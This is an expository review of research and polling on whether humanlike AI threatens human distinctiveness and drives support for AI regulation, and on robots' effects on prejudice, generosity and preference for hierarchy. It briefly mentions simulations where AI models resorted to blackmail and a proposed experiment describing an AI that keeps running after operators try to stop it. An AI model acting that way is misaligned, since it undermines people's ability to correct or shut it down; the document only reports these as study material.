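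### Describing AI in humanlike language

Corion's descriptions differed in their facts, since an AI that can turn itself on is more autonomous than one that cannot. Writers can also make a machine seem more human without changing the facts, for example by saying that it "thinks" about a problem rather than "processes" it. Critics worry that such language misleads the public about what AI can do and distorts policy priorities.

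*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested this worry with 815 Americans without a background in computer science. Between January and May 2026, participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films, songs or products. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content. The humanlike version presented the AI as acting by itself and used verbs people usually apply to humans. For example, it stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

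Participants answered questions before and after reading either the humanlike or the plain version, and the researchers compared how much each group's answers changed. They reported the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 7 for no effect means that the data are seven times as likely if the wording makes no difference as they are under the researchers' assumptions about what a real effect would look like.

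| Opinion | Effect of humanlike wording, language models | Effect of humanlike wording, recommendation systems | Bayes factor for no effect, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI (five-point scale) | +0.12 | −0.06 | 7.1 |
| Safety testing can prevent harm (five-point scale) | −0.09 | +0.03 | 8.0 |
| AI is good for society (five-point scale) | 0.00 | +0.05 | 8.2 |
| AI will replace human workers (scale from 0 to 1) | +0.03 | −0.01 | 9.2 |

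The effects were tiny and inconsistent in direction. With humanlike wording, people were slightly more worried about losing control of language models and slightly less worried about losing control of recommendation systems, but neither difference was statistically significant. The combined evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI will be as good as human teachers. Humanlike wording did not clearly change how people assigned responsibility for accidents among users, developers and the AI itself.

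These results also rule out large effects more firmly than small ones. The researchers treated half a point on a five-point scale as a small but meaningful effect. When they repeated the analysis with a quarter of a point, they found moderate evidence for no effect on only two of the 13 outcomes for language models, down from seven, and on three for recommendation systems, down from ten. Most of the others became inconclusive, so the wording could still have effects of a tenth of a point.

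A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after leaving Google, and simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on the five-point scale, while it rose slightly in the other groups. Participants' opinions can therefore change in a single session, although the humanlike wording did not change them.

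The warnings probably also increased fear of losing control, although the paper reports that result as inconclusive. The researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, and the later questions, including one about turning AI off, seem to have been harder to agree with. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among people who had read the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups. The paper tests whether each group's change differs from zero, which does not measure this difference between groups.

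The study did not measure support for AI regulation, so it tests only whether humanlike language changes beliefs that might lead to such support. It also did not measure whether the humanlike articles made AI seem more human or blurred the boundary between humans and machines. Nearly nine in ten participants had used a chatbot, so changing a few verbs may not have altered their idea of what one is. If the wording did not produce distinctiveness threat, the study provides no evidence about the effects of that threat.

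Together with the Corion experiments, the study suggests that people respond more to what they learn about AI than to the style in which it is presented. Saying that an AI chooses its own goals slightly raised perceived harm, and describing disasters changed overall opinion much more. Saying that a model "thinks" had neither effect. The studies used different questions and participants, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

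### The experiment that is still missing

No experiment has varied distinctiveness threat by itself and then measured support for several kinds of rule. A researcher would have to keep the machine the same and vary only what its abilities mean for human uniqueness, to avoid also changing how dangerous the machine seems.

An experiment could vary the threat to human uniqueness by changing what people read about humans. All participants would read about the same AI system, which plans delivery routes several days ahead. Half would first read that planning ahead sets humans apart from all other animals, and the other half would first read that apes and ravens plan ahead too. The system would be equally dangerous in both cases, but only the first group would have reason to see it as matching a uniquely human ability. Pauketat and colleagues cite supporting research in which nonhumans posed a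 greater threat to abilities that people consider uniquely human, such as wisdom, than to abilities that people already share with animals, such as feeling pain.

However, participants who read that only humans can plan may conclude that planning is very difficult and that the AI must be unusually powerful. To check for this, the researchers would need to ask participants how capable and dangerous the system seems. If those ratings differed between the groups, the experiment would have changed realistic threat as well.

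Experiments should also vary danger separately from the threat to human uniqueness. Half of each group could read that operators can always stop the AI system, and the other half that it sometimes keeps running after operators try to stop it. This would show whether a loss of uniqueness affects policy opinions as much as a loss of control does.

Realistic threat and identity threat are hard to measure separately. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) used separate items for each in a survey of 300 Americans. The realistic threat items covered matters such as job losses, while the identity threat items included the statement that advances in robotics are "challenging the very essence of what it means to be human". The identity items had low internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.50 after the researchers dropped one of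 the four, compared with 0.72 for realistic threat. A new experiment would need a more consistent scale, because otherwise a weak result could reflect poor measurement.

The policy questions should cover rules that address different worries. The table shows which rules each kind of threat is expected to make more popular.

| Rule | Machines make humans less distinct | Machines are hard to control |
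|---|---|---|
| Independent safety tests before release | Little change | More support |
| A reliable off switch | Little change | More support |
| Limits on humanlike faces and voices | More support | Little change |
| Reserving certain roles, such as judge or priest, for humans | More support | Some increase |
| A ban on developing the system | More support | More support |

If distinctiveness threat increased support for every rule, including safety tests, it would be making people favor regulation in general. If it affected support only for the limits on humanlike design and the roles reserved for humans, people would be choosing rules that fit their objection. The Corion experiments measured only support for bans, which is the least informative measure because both threats could increase it.

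People who support one kind of rule may also support another. Pauketat and Anthis asked participants whether they would campaign for the rights of AI and whether they would sign a petition to protect people from harmful AI. Both researchers expected the answers to conflict, but people who were more willing to do one tended to be more willing to do the other. The researchers suspected that the questions had confused people. Some participants may also be more willing than others to sign petitions. Comparing each person's support for different rules would help separate a preference for safety tests from general support for regulation.

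Such an experiment would have to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 3,100 participants in two equal groups, and an effect of 0.06 takes about 8,700, six times as many as in Experiment 4. A description that produced more threat would require fewer participants, only a quarter as many if it doubled the effect on policy opinions.

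## What surveys show about why people want AI regulated

Surveys reach far more people than experiments do and cover policies that politicians are debating, but they can't replace the missing experiment. In late 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted safety standards for AI, while far fewer wanted companies to stop developing it. Support for restrictions is strongest among people who think AI is dangerous. Pollsters rarely ask about human uniqueness, so nobody knows how much of that support comes from feeling that AI threatens it. That feeling is probably not the main cause, because most people who love AI also want more regulation.

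### Standards, slowing down and stopping

Americans' support for regulating AI depends on what a rule would do. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down, the most popular option, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

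CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC in which another 27% considered the pace about right and 8% too slow. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

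| What people supported or believed | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US guardrails for AI are very or somewhat important | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 91% |
| Companies should have to meet independent safety standards | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 86% |
| It is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control | AP-NORC, reported by Fortune, October | About 80% |
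| There should be more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, reported by Fortune, October | 64% |
| Companies should slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 47% |
| Companies should stop until safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 30% |

Some pollsters have political positions. Navigator is a progressive project that also advises on political messaging, and the AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), favors AI regulation. In the institute's June survey, 1,007 likely voters made a series of choices between policies, and mandatory safety and security standards were the most popular choice whenever they were offered. But Quinnipiac and AP-NORC also found large majorities for safety measures, so sponsorship alone can't explain the results.

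The wording of survey questions affects how much support people express for regulation. "Guardrails" are easy to support because the word could mean anything from age limits to a ban. Even the 30% who chose to stop development were endorsing a conditional pause, not a permanent ban.

### Making people choose

Survey respondents can call several goals important without having to choose between them. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults said it was highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, so some of them must also have wanted strong human control. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to choose between such goals in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

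They used a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of options that differ in several features and works out from their choices how much each feature matters. Respondents saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one. Each proposal had three features:

- **Purpose:** to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation.
- **Rule-maker:** government authorities or technology firms.
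- **Level:** national or international.

A computer combined these features at random. Every respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because the features were random, safety and innovation proposals were on average the same in every respect but their purpose, so if people picked safety proposals more often, the purpose was the reason.

A safety purpose raised a proposal's chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points. Putting governments rather than firms in charge and choosing international over national rules each added only about 3 points.

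The 12.5-point figure understates how often people chose safety over innovation when they had to decide between them. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the whole advantage must come from the other 57%. Dividing 12.5 by 0.57 gives a gap of about 22 points, so people chose safety in roughly 61% of those pairs and innovation in 39%.

That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the 86% support for safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll. Many people who support standards may be unwilling to put safety first when the alternative is a rule that promotes innovation. The comparison is loose because the questions and countries differed. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

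### Other countries and military AI

Most people in each of the seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation, but people in the countries with the highest agreement did not always put the most weight on safety.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Weak, not statistically significant |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Among the strongest |
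| United States | 5.40 | Among the strongest |
| Germany | 5.30 | Among the strongest |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Somewhat weaker |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Somewhat weaker |
| India | 4.77 | Modest |

Chinese respondents also gave every proposal higher ratings than people elsewhere did, which suggests they used the scale differently. Their choices are therefore a better guide to their views than their ratings. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about economic growth from technology. The study did not measure beliefs about human uniqueness, so it can't show whether those beliefs also vary between countries.

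Opinion varied more between countries on who should make the rules. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to technology firms, while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. Chinese respondents favored national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries favored international ones.

Military AI is a useful test because machines might decide whom to kill. Safety proposals had an advantage of 13.7 points in warfare, compared with 12.1 in the workplace and 11.8 in policing. International rules also had a larger advantage in warfare (5.0 points, compared with about 2 in the other two areas), perhaps because weapons in one country endanger people in others.

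People can want safe rules for military AI without opposing it, which is another reason to keep support for regulation separate from opposition to the technology. Someone who fears AI might want their own army to have it because a rival army could get it first. People who see AI as risky could therefore support both strict rules for companies and more spending on AI weapons.

### Few polls ask about human uniqueness

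The conjoint experiment shows that people want safety, but it doesn't show which dangers they have in mind. Navigator asked people to pick their top two concerns about AI. Safety and security came first (44%), followed by the economy and society (35% each). The option about society covered fake content, dependence on AI, and students who fail to develop skills. Someone who dislikes the blurring of the line between humans and machines might have chosen it because no other option was closer.

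In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of adults worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fear of human criminals or governments has little to do with human uniqueness. The people in the larger group may still find humanlike machines disturbing, but that was not their main worry in this poll.

The AP-NORC question about keeping AI "under human control" is harder to interpret because people may call human control extremely important for different reasons. Some may want to be able to switch AI off, while others may believe that humans should rank above machines even if the machines are perfectly safe.

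A somewhat more relevant survey, conducted by Elon University in July 2025, asked 1,005 American adults how AI would affect 12 human traits over the next decade. Pessimists outnumbered optimists on every trait. For social and emotional intelligence, 55% expected harm and 9% expected benefit. The figures were 53% and 14% for deep thinking, and 42% and 9% for identity and purpose in life.

These answers concern what AI will do to people, whereas distinctiveness threat concerns what machines have in common with people. Someone can think calculators weakened mental arithmetic without thinking that calculators resemble humans. The answers about identity and purpose are the closest to distinctiveness threat, but a person who expects to lose a meaningful job could also give them. When asked about "the essence of being human", 41% expected equal amounts of good and bad change, and 25% expected mostly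 bad change.

### Banning sentient AI

The AIMS survey provides the best survey evidence linking a humanlike quality to a policy. In its 2024 wave, 66% of a nationally representative sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Support was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023.

Feelings do not by themselves give a machine new ways to hurt people, so a person concerned only with safety should find other bans more urgent. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports average support for three bans in the 2023 survey, on a seven-point scale: 4.82 for a ban on sentient AI, 4.66 for a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 4.64 for a ban on data centers large enough to train such AI.

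Support for the ban on sentience was therefore at least as high as for the two bans aimed at powerful AI. Distinctiveness threat would predict this if people regard feelings as the core of being human. But the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and it could have other explanations. People may be concerned for the machines, or they may assume that a sentient machine is also autonomous, an assumption that was common in the Corion experiments.

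The estimate also depends on how researchers recruit people. On Prolific, an online platform that many psychologists use, only 57% supported the ban. Prolific users also saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers accounted for demographics. Experiments that recruit from such platforms may therefore understate how worried the public is. This problem affects comparisons between randomly assigned groups less, although a description could still affect Prolific users and the wider public differently.

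In an older experiment on whether the name of the technology matters, GovAI, a research center on AI governance, asked 2,000 Americans whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. Agreement was 0.09 points lower for "robots" than for "AI", a difference that could be due to chance. If people were reacting to humanlike machines, "robots" might have increased support, because the word suggests a body. The result is weak evidence against an effect of humanlikeness, since agreement was already high and "robots" may have made people think of factory arms as easily as androids.

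### How much perceived risk explains

Bullock and colleagues used 2023 AIMS data from 1,099 Americans to compare several possible explanations for why people support AI regulation. They ran a regression, which estimates how support changes with one factor while the others stay the same. The table shows how many standard deviations support changes when a factor increases by one standard deviation.

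| Factor | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for regulation. Demographics and trust together explained at most 28% of the variation in support, and adding perceived risk raised this to 46%.

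The previous section raised the possibility that such links come partly from people who agree with every statement. The questions about slowing down provide a partial check, because one of the three was a statement *against* regulation. Someone who agreed with everything would have both endorsed and opposed slowing AI. Perceived risk still correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing down, close to its correlation of 0.64 with support for bans, where all three statements pointed the same way. A habit of agreeing is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although a general dislike of AI could still be.

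The survey's measure of perceived risk might also partly capture distinctiveness threat. Apart from one question about human extinction, its risk items were much the same as those in the Corion experiments, and those items do not separate realistic from symbolic threats.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey suggests that fear is not the only reason people want AI regulated. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. But people in the middle scored 0.21 points lower than the opportunity group. If fear were the only motive, support should have risen steadily as people saw more risk.

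The factors in that analysis, including country, age, education, trust and ideology, together explained only about 15% of the variation in support. The rest may reflect reasons the researchers did not measure, such as distinctiveness threat, as well as careless answers and the limits of a single survey question.

### Jobs and the economy

Many people worry about AI's effect on work. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by Fortune, pictured self-driving trucks on the highway around the clock. Losing work to those trucks is a realistic threat, and he would face it even if they looked and behaved nothing like people.

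The best evidence that such worries affect policy opinions comes from an experiment in Heinrich and Witko's *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers gave people news about how technology will affect either routine jobs or white-collar jobs that involve thinking, and gave a comparison group no such news. They expected the news to increase support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of work it described.

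The news about jobs had only a modest effect on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly, in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted. These people may have been better able to see what the news meant for their own work. Heinrich and Witko could randomly assign who saw the news but not who knew about technology, so something else about knowledgeable people could explain their stronger response.

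News that AI can do white-collar work could also produce distinctiveness threat, since it describes a machine matching a human ability. But a threat to humans as a group should affect manual workers and professionals alike, so a stronger response to news about one's own type of job is easier to explain by self-interest.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no such sign of self-interest. Professionals, other skilled office workers and manual workers differed little in their support for regulation once the researchers accounted for education, income and other factors. Job worries may be so widespread that occupation no longer predicts them, or people may worry about other workers as much as about themselves.

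Economic anxiety is also related to feelings about AI. In the Navigator poll, 49% of people who were uneasy about their finances or the economy felt more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who were economically confident. The gap is large, but the question was about anxiety rather than support for regulation, and some people may be more anxious about everything.

### Trust, values and party

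People may want rules because they distrust the companies building AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults have little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Bullock and colleagues found that, after accounting for perceived risk, people who trusted the companies less were more supportive of slowing development, though not of bans. This distrust does not require any view about machines, since someone who considers a chatbot a mere tool can still want inspectors to check it.

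People who trusted governments were less supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. This is probably because they also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself. When Bullock and colleagues held those kinds of trust constant, and measured trust in government together with belief in its power to regulate, the relationship became positive. This suggests that people are more willing to support rules they think someone can enforce.

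Lundgren and Tallberg found no reliable link between trust in companies or governments and general support for regulation, but trust did affect whom people wanted to write the rules. In the Navigator poll, where people could choose up to three regulators, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies.

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 Americans in 2021 and found that four broad values were important predictors of attitudes toward AI: individualism, belief in equality between groups, general aversion to risk, and skepticism about technology. None of these is a belief in human uniqueness. The questions on skepticism were about profits, discomfort with new technology and whether it has become "dangerous and unmanageable", so a person could score high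 without comparing machines with people.

Support for AI regulation in the United States differs by party, but the Navigator poll found that majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more regulation. The AP-NORC poll found a wider gap on speed. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said that AI is developing too fast.

These gaps may reflect the positions of political leaders more than deeper beliefs. President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI development. In the 2023 data, collected under a Democratic president, conservatives were somewhat more supportive of banning advanced AI, and political orientation was unrelated to support for slowing it down. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulation across the seven countries they studied.

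Germany may be different. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people there from June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people considered the European Union's AI rules adequate. The link with views of the EU rules is partly circular, since people who want strict rules are more likely to call the existing ones too weak.

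The German survey also included a question on whether AI will produce content that people can't distinguish from human work. The question is close to the idea of a blurred boundary, but it didn't cover whether people minded.

### People who love AI also want rules

In the Navigator poll, 62% of frequent AI users and 57% of people who love the technology wanted more regulation. Frequent users were more likely to be hopeful than anxious about AI (40% versus 26%), while people who rarely or never used it were far more likely to be anxious than hopeful (58% versus 11%). Support for regulation therefore differed only slightly despite the large difference in feelings about AI.

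This is hard to square with distinctiveness threat as the main cause. People who love AI should feel less threatened by it, yet their support was only nine points below the national figure of 66%. That gap also has to cover every other reason for disliking AI, such as fear of unemployment or distrust of companies. (The gap between admirers and everyone else is slightly larger, because the national figure includes the admirers.)

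O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found a similar pattern among 425 master's students who had just finished a course on AI. On a five-point scale, the students were 1.17 points more supportive of using AI than the public was, but the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on government regulation. Among the public, believing that AI is beneficial made people more willing to see it used, but had no similar effect on their views about governing it. Many people seem to treat AI like cars or medicines, which they value and still expect the government to regulate.

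In a UK experiment, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 working-age participants use generative AI. These participants became more positive about the technology and did not feel more at risk from it, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. The researchers attribute this shift to participants' concern for society rather than for themselves. The result concerns social policy rather than AI regulation, but it suggests that people can want more from government without feeling personally threatened.

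None of this rules out a smaller role for distinctiveness threat. People who love AI may still feel threatened by it. Grundke found that people who lost to a machine felt more threatened and were also keener to work with it. Admirers and critics may also want regulation for different reasons, which a general question like Navigator's can't reveal. Pollsters could find out more by asking people whether AI blurs the line between humans and machines, whether this troubles them, and which kinds of rules they support.

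## Effects on attitudes toward other people and hierarchy

People who feel threatened by machines may also treat one another differently. Suppose the schoolteacher who is troubled by an android in the classroom has a colleague from another country. The teacher might feel closer to that colleague because they are both human. Or the teacher might see the colleague as a rival for the few jobs the androids leave, and become less willing to help.

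According to the common ingroup identity model, prejudice falls when people start to see themselves and an outgroup as parts of one larger group. Machines could encourage this by making the differences between humans look small. Realistic group conflict theory predicts that prejudice will rise if machines leave fewer jobs, because groups of people will compete harder for them. Psychologists have found some evidence for both.

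### Evidence that robots bring people together

*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies with 3,312 participants. In the first, 181 people rated how anxious they felt about robots, immigrants, and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation. Those who were more anxious about robots tended to be slightly less anxious about the human groups (correlation −0.18).

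When the researchers controlled for age, gender and politics, they first subtracted each person's average answer from that person's ratings. This removes the effect of some people rating everything highly, but it can also create a negative relationship between ratings, because a person who rates robots far above their own average must rate something else below it.

The experiments are better evidence. In one, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were increasingly taking human jobs or that robots were just a fad. Those who read about robots taking jobs were less prejudiced, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. However, two of the three differences were only just statistically significant, and the third was not significant.

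In another experiment, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of the four human groups as a child's spouse, a boss, a politician, a surgeon or a military commander. Half of them also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and this half rated the humans about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. They may have felt closer to other humans, or the humans may just have seemed more acceptable in comparison with a robot.

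That objection applies less to an experiment in which people divided bonuses among the workers of an imaginary community. On average, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers when all the workers were human, but only $1.29 less when some were robots. The gap between Asian and White workers also shrank, but not reliably.

The last two studies tested whether feeling close to all humans, which Jackson and colleagues call panhumanism, explains these effects. People who wrote about the growing robot workforce placed about one more group, out of 12, in the same category as themselves. But they were no less prejudiced overall than people who wrote about breakfast or an anxious moment. In the final study of 607 people, a message about robots increased both panhumanism and acceptance of other groups. The message also asked readers to consider how they might feel about other humans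 if robots became more common, which may have hinted at the expected answer.

Surveys in China offer some further support. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* distinguishes experience with AI, which requires some understanding of how it works, from exposure to it. Among 806 people, those with more experience identified more with humankind (0.30), while exposure made no reliable difference. In a later survey of 981 people, those who thought AI would replace almost all jobs identified more with humankind. Identification was higher still among those who saw AI as humanlike and expected human-level AI soon, as the unity prediction implies.

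These scores are hard to interpret, however, because the researchers subtracted each person's identification with China from their identification with humankind. A high score can mean weak identification with China. Scores fell after the COVID-19 outbreak because people identified more with China, while their identification with humankind did not clearly decline.

### Evidence that robots make people less generous

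Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion after eight studies in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*. They argue that robots cause collective anxiety, a worry about the future of humanity. Although shared worries can unite people, the researchers expected this one to divide them because robots seem to take away jobs and harm some groups more than others.

Their two largest studies used Eurobarometer, a survey of public opinion in the European Union. The first compared what 27,901 people in 28 countries thought about robots in 2017 with how often people in each country helped strangers, gave money or volunteered. Fear that robots destroy jobs was weakly related to less giving (−0.13). Everyone in a country received the same giving score, so the sample is much less informative than its size suggests. The researchers acknowledge that the study can't show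 whether the people who felt threatened were the ones who gave less.

The second study avoided this problem by using individual answers from 26,751 people in 2012. Those who saw robots as more threatening were less supportive of EU humanitarian aid (−0.15), and the relationship remained when the researchers compared people within the same country. But someone who was pessimistic about the economy could easily have feared for jobs and opposed spending on aid, without one opinion causing the other.

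The experiments address that concern. In one, 270 people watched robots either perform tasks skillfully or fail at them. Those who saw the skillful robots agreed slightly less with statements such as "I want to help others" (5.20 versus 5.44 on a seven-point scale). In another, people wrote about either the threats robots pose or robots helping humans. Those who wrote about threats rated themselves less likely to do things like give a stranger directions when running late (4.86 versus 5.11).

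Another experiment asked 400 people to name someone from either their ingroup or an outgroup and say how important it was to help that person. Reading that robots would replace workers lowered the ratings for outgroup members from 4.26 to 3.76 but made no difference for ingroup members. Xu, Zhang and Yu suggest that many participants in the ingroup condition named someone very close to them, whom they would help regardless.

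The researchers also measured behavior by asking 161 university students to write an encouraging letter to children in poor areas. Students who had first written about robot threats wrote letters about 40% shorter than those who had written about helpful robots. But the lengths varied so much within each group that a few very long letters could account for much of the gap.

### Automation and opposition to immigration

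Less generosity toward outsiders could also affect policy. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) presents 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of the studies used American and European data from 1986 to 2017. The more harmful people thought automation was for workers, the more negative their attitudes toward immigrants tended to be, even after the researchers accounted for political ideology and other worries about employment.

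The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes the final study, an experiment in which participants imagined that a company had to cut costs and decided what percentage of different kinds of workers it should lay off. They chose to lay off a larger share of immigrants when the company was automating jobs than when it was restructuring departments. Jobs were at risk in both versions, so automation seems to have made people harsher toward immigrants than layoffs alone did.

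Blaming immigrants for these losses is usually a mistake. *Misattributed blame* argues that trade, immigration and offshoring do not explain most of what has happened to affected workers, and that technology has played a large part. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people may blame foreigners when they don't realize that machines are taking the jobs. If so, better information about the causes should reduce that blame.

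Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang tested this. Evidence that automation was a much greater risk to jobs did not change people's views on immigration or trade. This gives little support to the hope that information will reduce hostility, but it also suggests that news about automation doesn't always increase it.

### A preference for hierarchy

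People who feel threatened by robots may also want a stricter social order. This argument comes from compensatory control theory, according to which people who feel they are losing control of their lives look for structure elsewhere. A hierarchy provides structure because everyone knows who gives orders and who follows them.

*Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy* reports three experiments with 1,128 Chinese participants in total. Dolan (2026), in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, describes how they worked:

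1. In the first, 270 people read that robots might replace human workers or that robots were just a fad. Those who read the threatening article felt less control over their own lives, and people who felt less control had a stronger preference for hierarchy.
2. In the second, 400 people read one of the same articles and then wrote about either a time when they felt in control or an ordinary routine. The threatening article increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who wrote about a routine.
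3. In the third, 458 people watched videos of skillful or clumsy robots and then read an essay about society. Watching skillful robots increased the preference for hierarchy when the essay described a disordered world without adequate laws. It had no significant effect when the essay described an orderly world whose laws could handle the ethical problems of AI.

The second experiment is the best evidence that control matters, because the researchers varied it directly instead of relying on mediation analysis. But remembering a time when they had control might also have put people in a better mood.

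The third experiment suggests that people are less drawn to hierarchy when they believe society can manage robots. But the essays varied how orderly society was in general as well as how well it governed AI, so rules on AI alone might be less reassuring. Feng Yu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the results might differ in Western countries because Chinese culture is relatively accepting of hierarchy.

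### Separating uniqueness from jobs

Most of this research can't isolate the effect of distinctiveness threat, because the materials either also raise fears about jobs or safety, or don't mention human uniqueness.

| Research | What differed between participants | Does it isolate the threat to uniqueness? |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, article | News that robots are taking jobs or are a fad | No, the article is about jobs |
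| Jackson and colleagues, ratings and bonuses | Whether robots appeared alongside humans | No, but jobs are less prominent |
| Xu, Zhang and Yu, Eurobarometer | Opinions about jobs, usefulness and the need for careful management | No, no question covers uniqueness |
| Xu, Zhang and Yu, essays | Writing about threats or about helpful robots | No, the instructions mention unemployment, insecurity and human nature |
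| Gamez-Djokic and Waytz | Concern about automation, or the reason for layoffs | No, the focus is on work |
| Hierarchy experiments | Articles about jobs or videos of robots | No |

The best attempt to separate the threat to jobs from the threat to human uniqueness is an experiment in *The influence of perceived robot threat on workplace objectification* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The 349 participants wrote about a robot taking their job, a robot so humanlike that it threatened their uniqueness as a human being, or robots helping people. A questionnaire measured workplace objectification, which means treating colleagues as tools, with statements such as "I rarely pay attention to colleagues' hopes and wishes".

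Participants who wrote about uniqueness scored higher on objectification than those who wrote about helpful robots (3.11 versus 2.85 on a seven-point scale), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Those who wrote about losing their job did not differ reliably from either group. A lower sense of control partly explained the effect of writing about uniqueness.

Xu, Wang and colleagues may have compared a stronger threat with a weaker one, so their results don't establish that losing human uniqueness damages relations at work more than the prospect of unemployment does. The uniqueness task also raised fears about jobs and safety, to 4.85 compared with 4.55 after the task about jobs. Participants read in its instructions that many robots match or exceed human abilities, which is alarming for practical reasons too.

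### Can both sets of results hold?

The two sides report effects of similar size. Jackson and colleagues estimate that reminders of robots reduce prejudice by 0.26 standard deviations on average. In the online experiments by Xu, Zhang and Yu, threat reduced willingness to help by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations, though in one experiment it reduced only willingness to help outgroup members.

Xu, Zhang and Yu suggest that the results differ because Jackson and colleagues mostly reminded people that robots exist, whereas they made robots seem threatening. This can't be the whole explanation, because both teams used very similar articles that described robots either as taking jobs or as a fad. After reading about robots taking jobs, Americans became slightly less prejudiced, while Chinese readers became less willing to help someone from an outgroup.

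The questions the researchers asked next may matter more. Jackson and colleagues asked about broad groups, such as immigrants, whom readers could start to see as fellow humans. Xu, Zhang and Yu told participants to name a person from a group they did not belong to, which made it harder to think of that person as one of "us". A reader might become more tolerant of immigrants in general and still not want to help a disliked neighbor. Cultural differences also can't be ruled out, because no experiment measured both outcomes in both countries.

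The findings on panhumanism conflict more directly. In an experiment with 401 employed people in China, Xu, Wang and colleagues found that participants felt almost equally close to humanity after reading the threatening article (4.32) and the reassuring one (4.28). But both articles were about robots, so if the mere presence of robots makes people feel closer to other humans, both articles may have had that effect.

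Jackson and colleagues propose that people unite when they see robots as a rival group and compete when they see automation as an economic change. This fits their experiments with humanoid robots and the research on immigration, though it doesn't explain the opposite reactions to similar articles. It also fits data they collected from 37 countries. Prejudice had increased more in the countries that automated fastest, partly because of rising unemployment, which can last for years, whereas an experiment can remind people of their shared humanity for only a few minutes.

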